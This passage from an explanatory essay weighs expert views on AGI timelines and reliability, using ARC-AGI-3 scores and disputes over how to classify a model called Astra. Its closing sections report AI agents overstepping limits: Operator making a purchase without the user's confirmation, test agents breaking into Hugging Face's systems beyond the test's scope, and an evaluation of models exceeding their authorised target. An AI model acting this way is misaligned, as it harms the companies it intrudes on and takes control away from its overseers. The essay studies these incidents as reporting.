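François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has made a similar argument. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* recalls an older podcast interview in which he called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. It also says that no model has come close to the mark on ARC-AGI, which is no longer true of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed, describes the model as meaningful progress towards generalisation.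 One can still argue that another approach would have been faster, but low scores on these games no longer support that argument.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, put AGI about a decade away in an interview that predates Astra. He based this partly on reliability in self-driving, where he found that each additional nine, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. On this view, the capability exists, but it will be a long time before anyone can depend on it. The view would look wrong if error rates on real work began to fall tenfold every year.

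Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of Rabanser's co-authors, also base their argument on unreliability. In their study, they treat reliability as independent of capability, so a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable. Their argument concerns when companies can safely hand work over to AI, and it is compatible with AGI arriving early or late.

People who expect AGI soon tend to see the remaining failures as training failures and unreliability that the next few models will reduce. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, which is good evidence that some failures disappear quickly. It is weaker evidence about work that no program can score, where both training and measuring progress are harder.

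Some of the disagreement comes from how people define AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* compares two verdicts on Astra. The research firm Forrester classifies it as an early form of "competent AGI", based on learning, collaboration and tool-building, although its analysts accept that Astra retains what it learns for only one session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. The AGI Society considers the published evidence insufficient, and distinguishes abilities that Astra lacks from abilities that nobody has tested. Forrester and the AGI Society could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

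### Unreliable systems can still do serious harm

A system can be too unreliable to count as AGI and still be dangerous. Suppose an AI agent has only a 5% chance of breaking into a company's network on each attempt. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model's unreliability is therefore not a reason to worry less about its misuse.

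Unreliable systems also cause unintended harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and an OpenAI agent, Operator, that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. More capable agents can do more damage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were able to carry out an attack, but OpenAI couldn't rely on them to stay within the limits of the test.

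OpenAI later used that incident to build an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. No failures in 100 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. For an agent that handles 10,000 difficult tasks a day, that could mean up to 300 violations a day. Weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.
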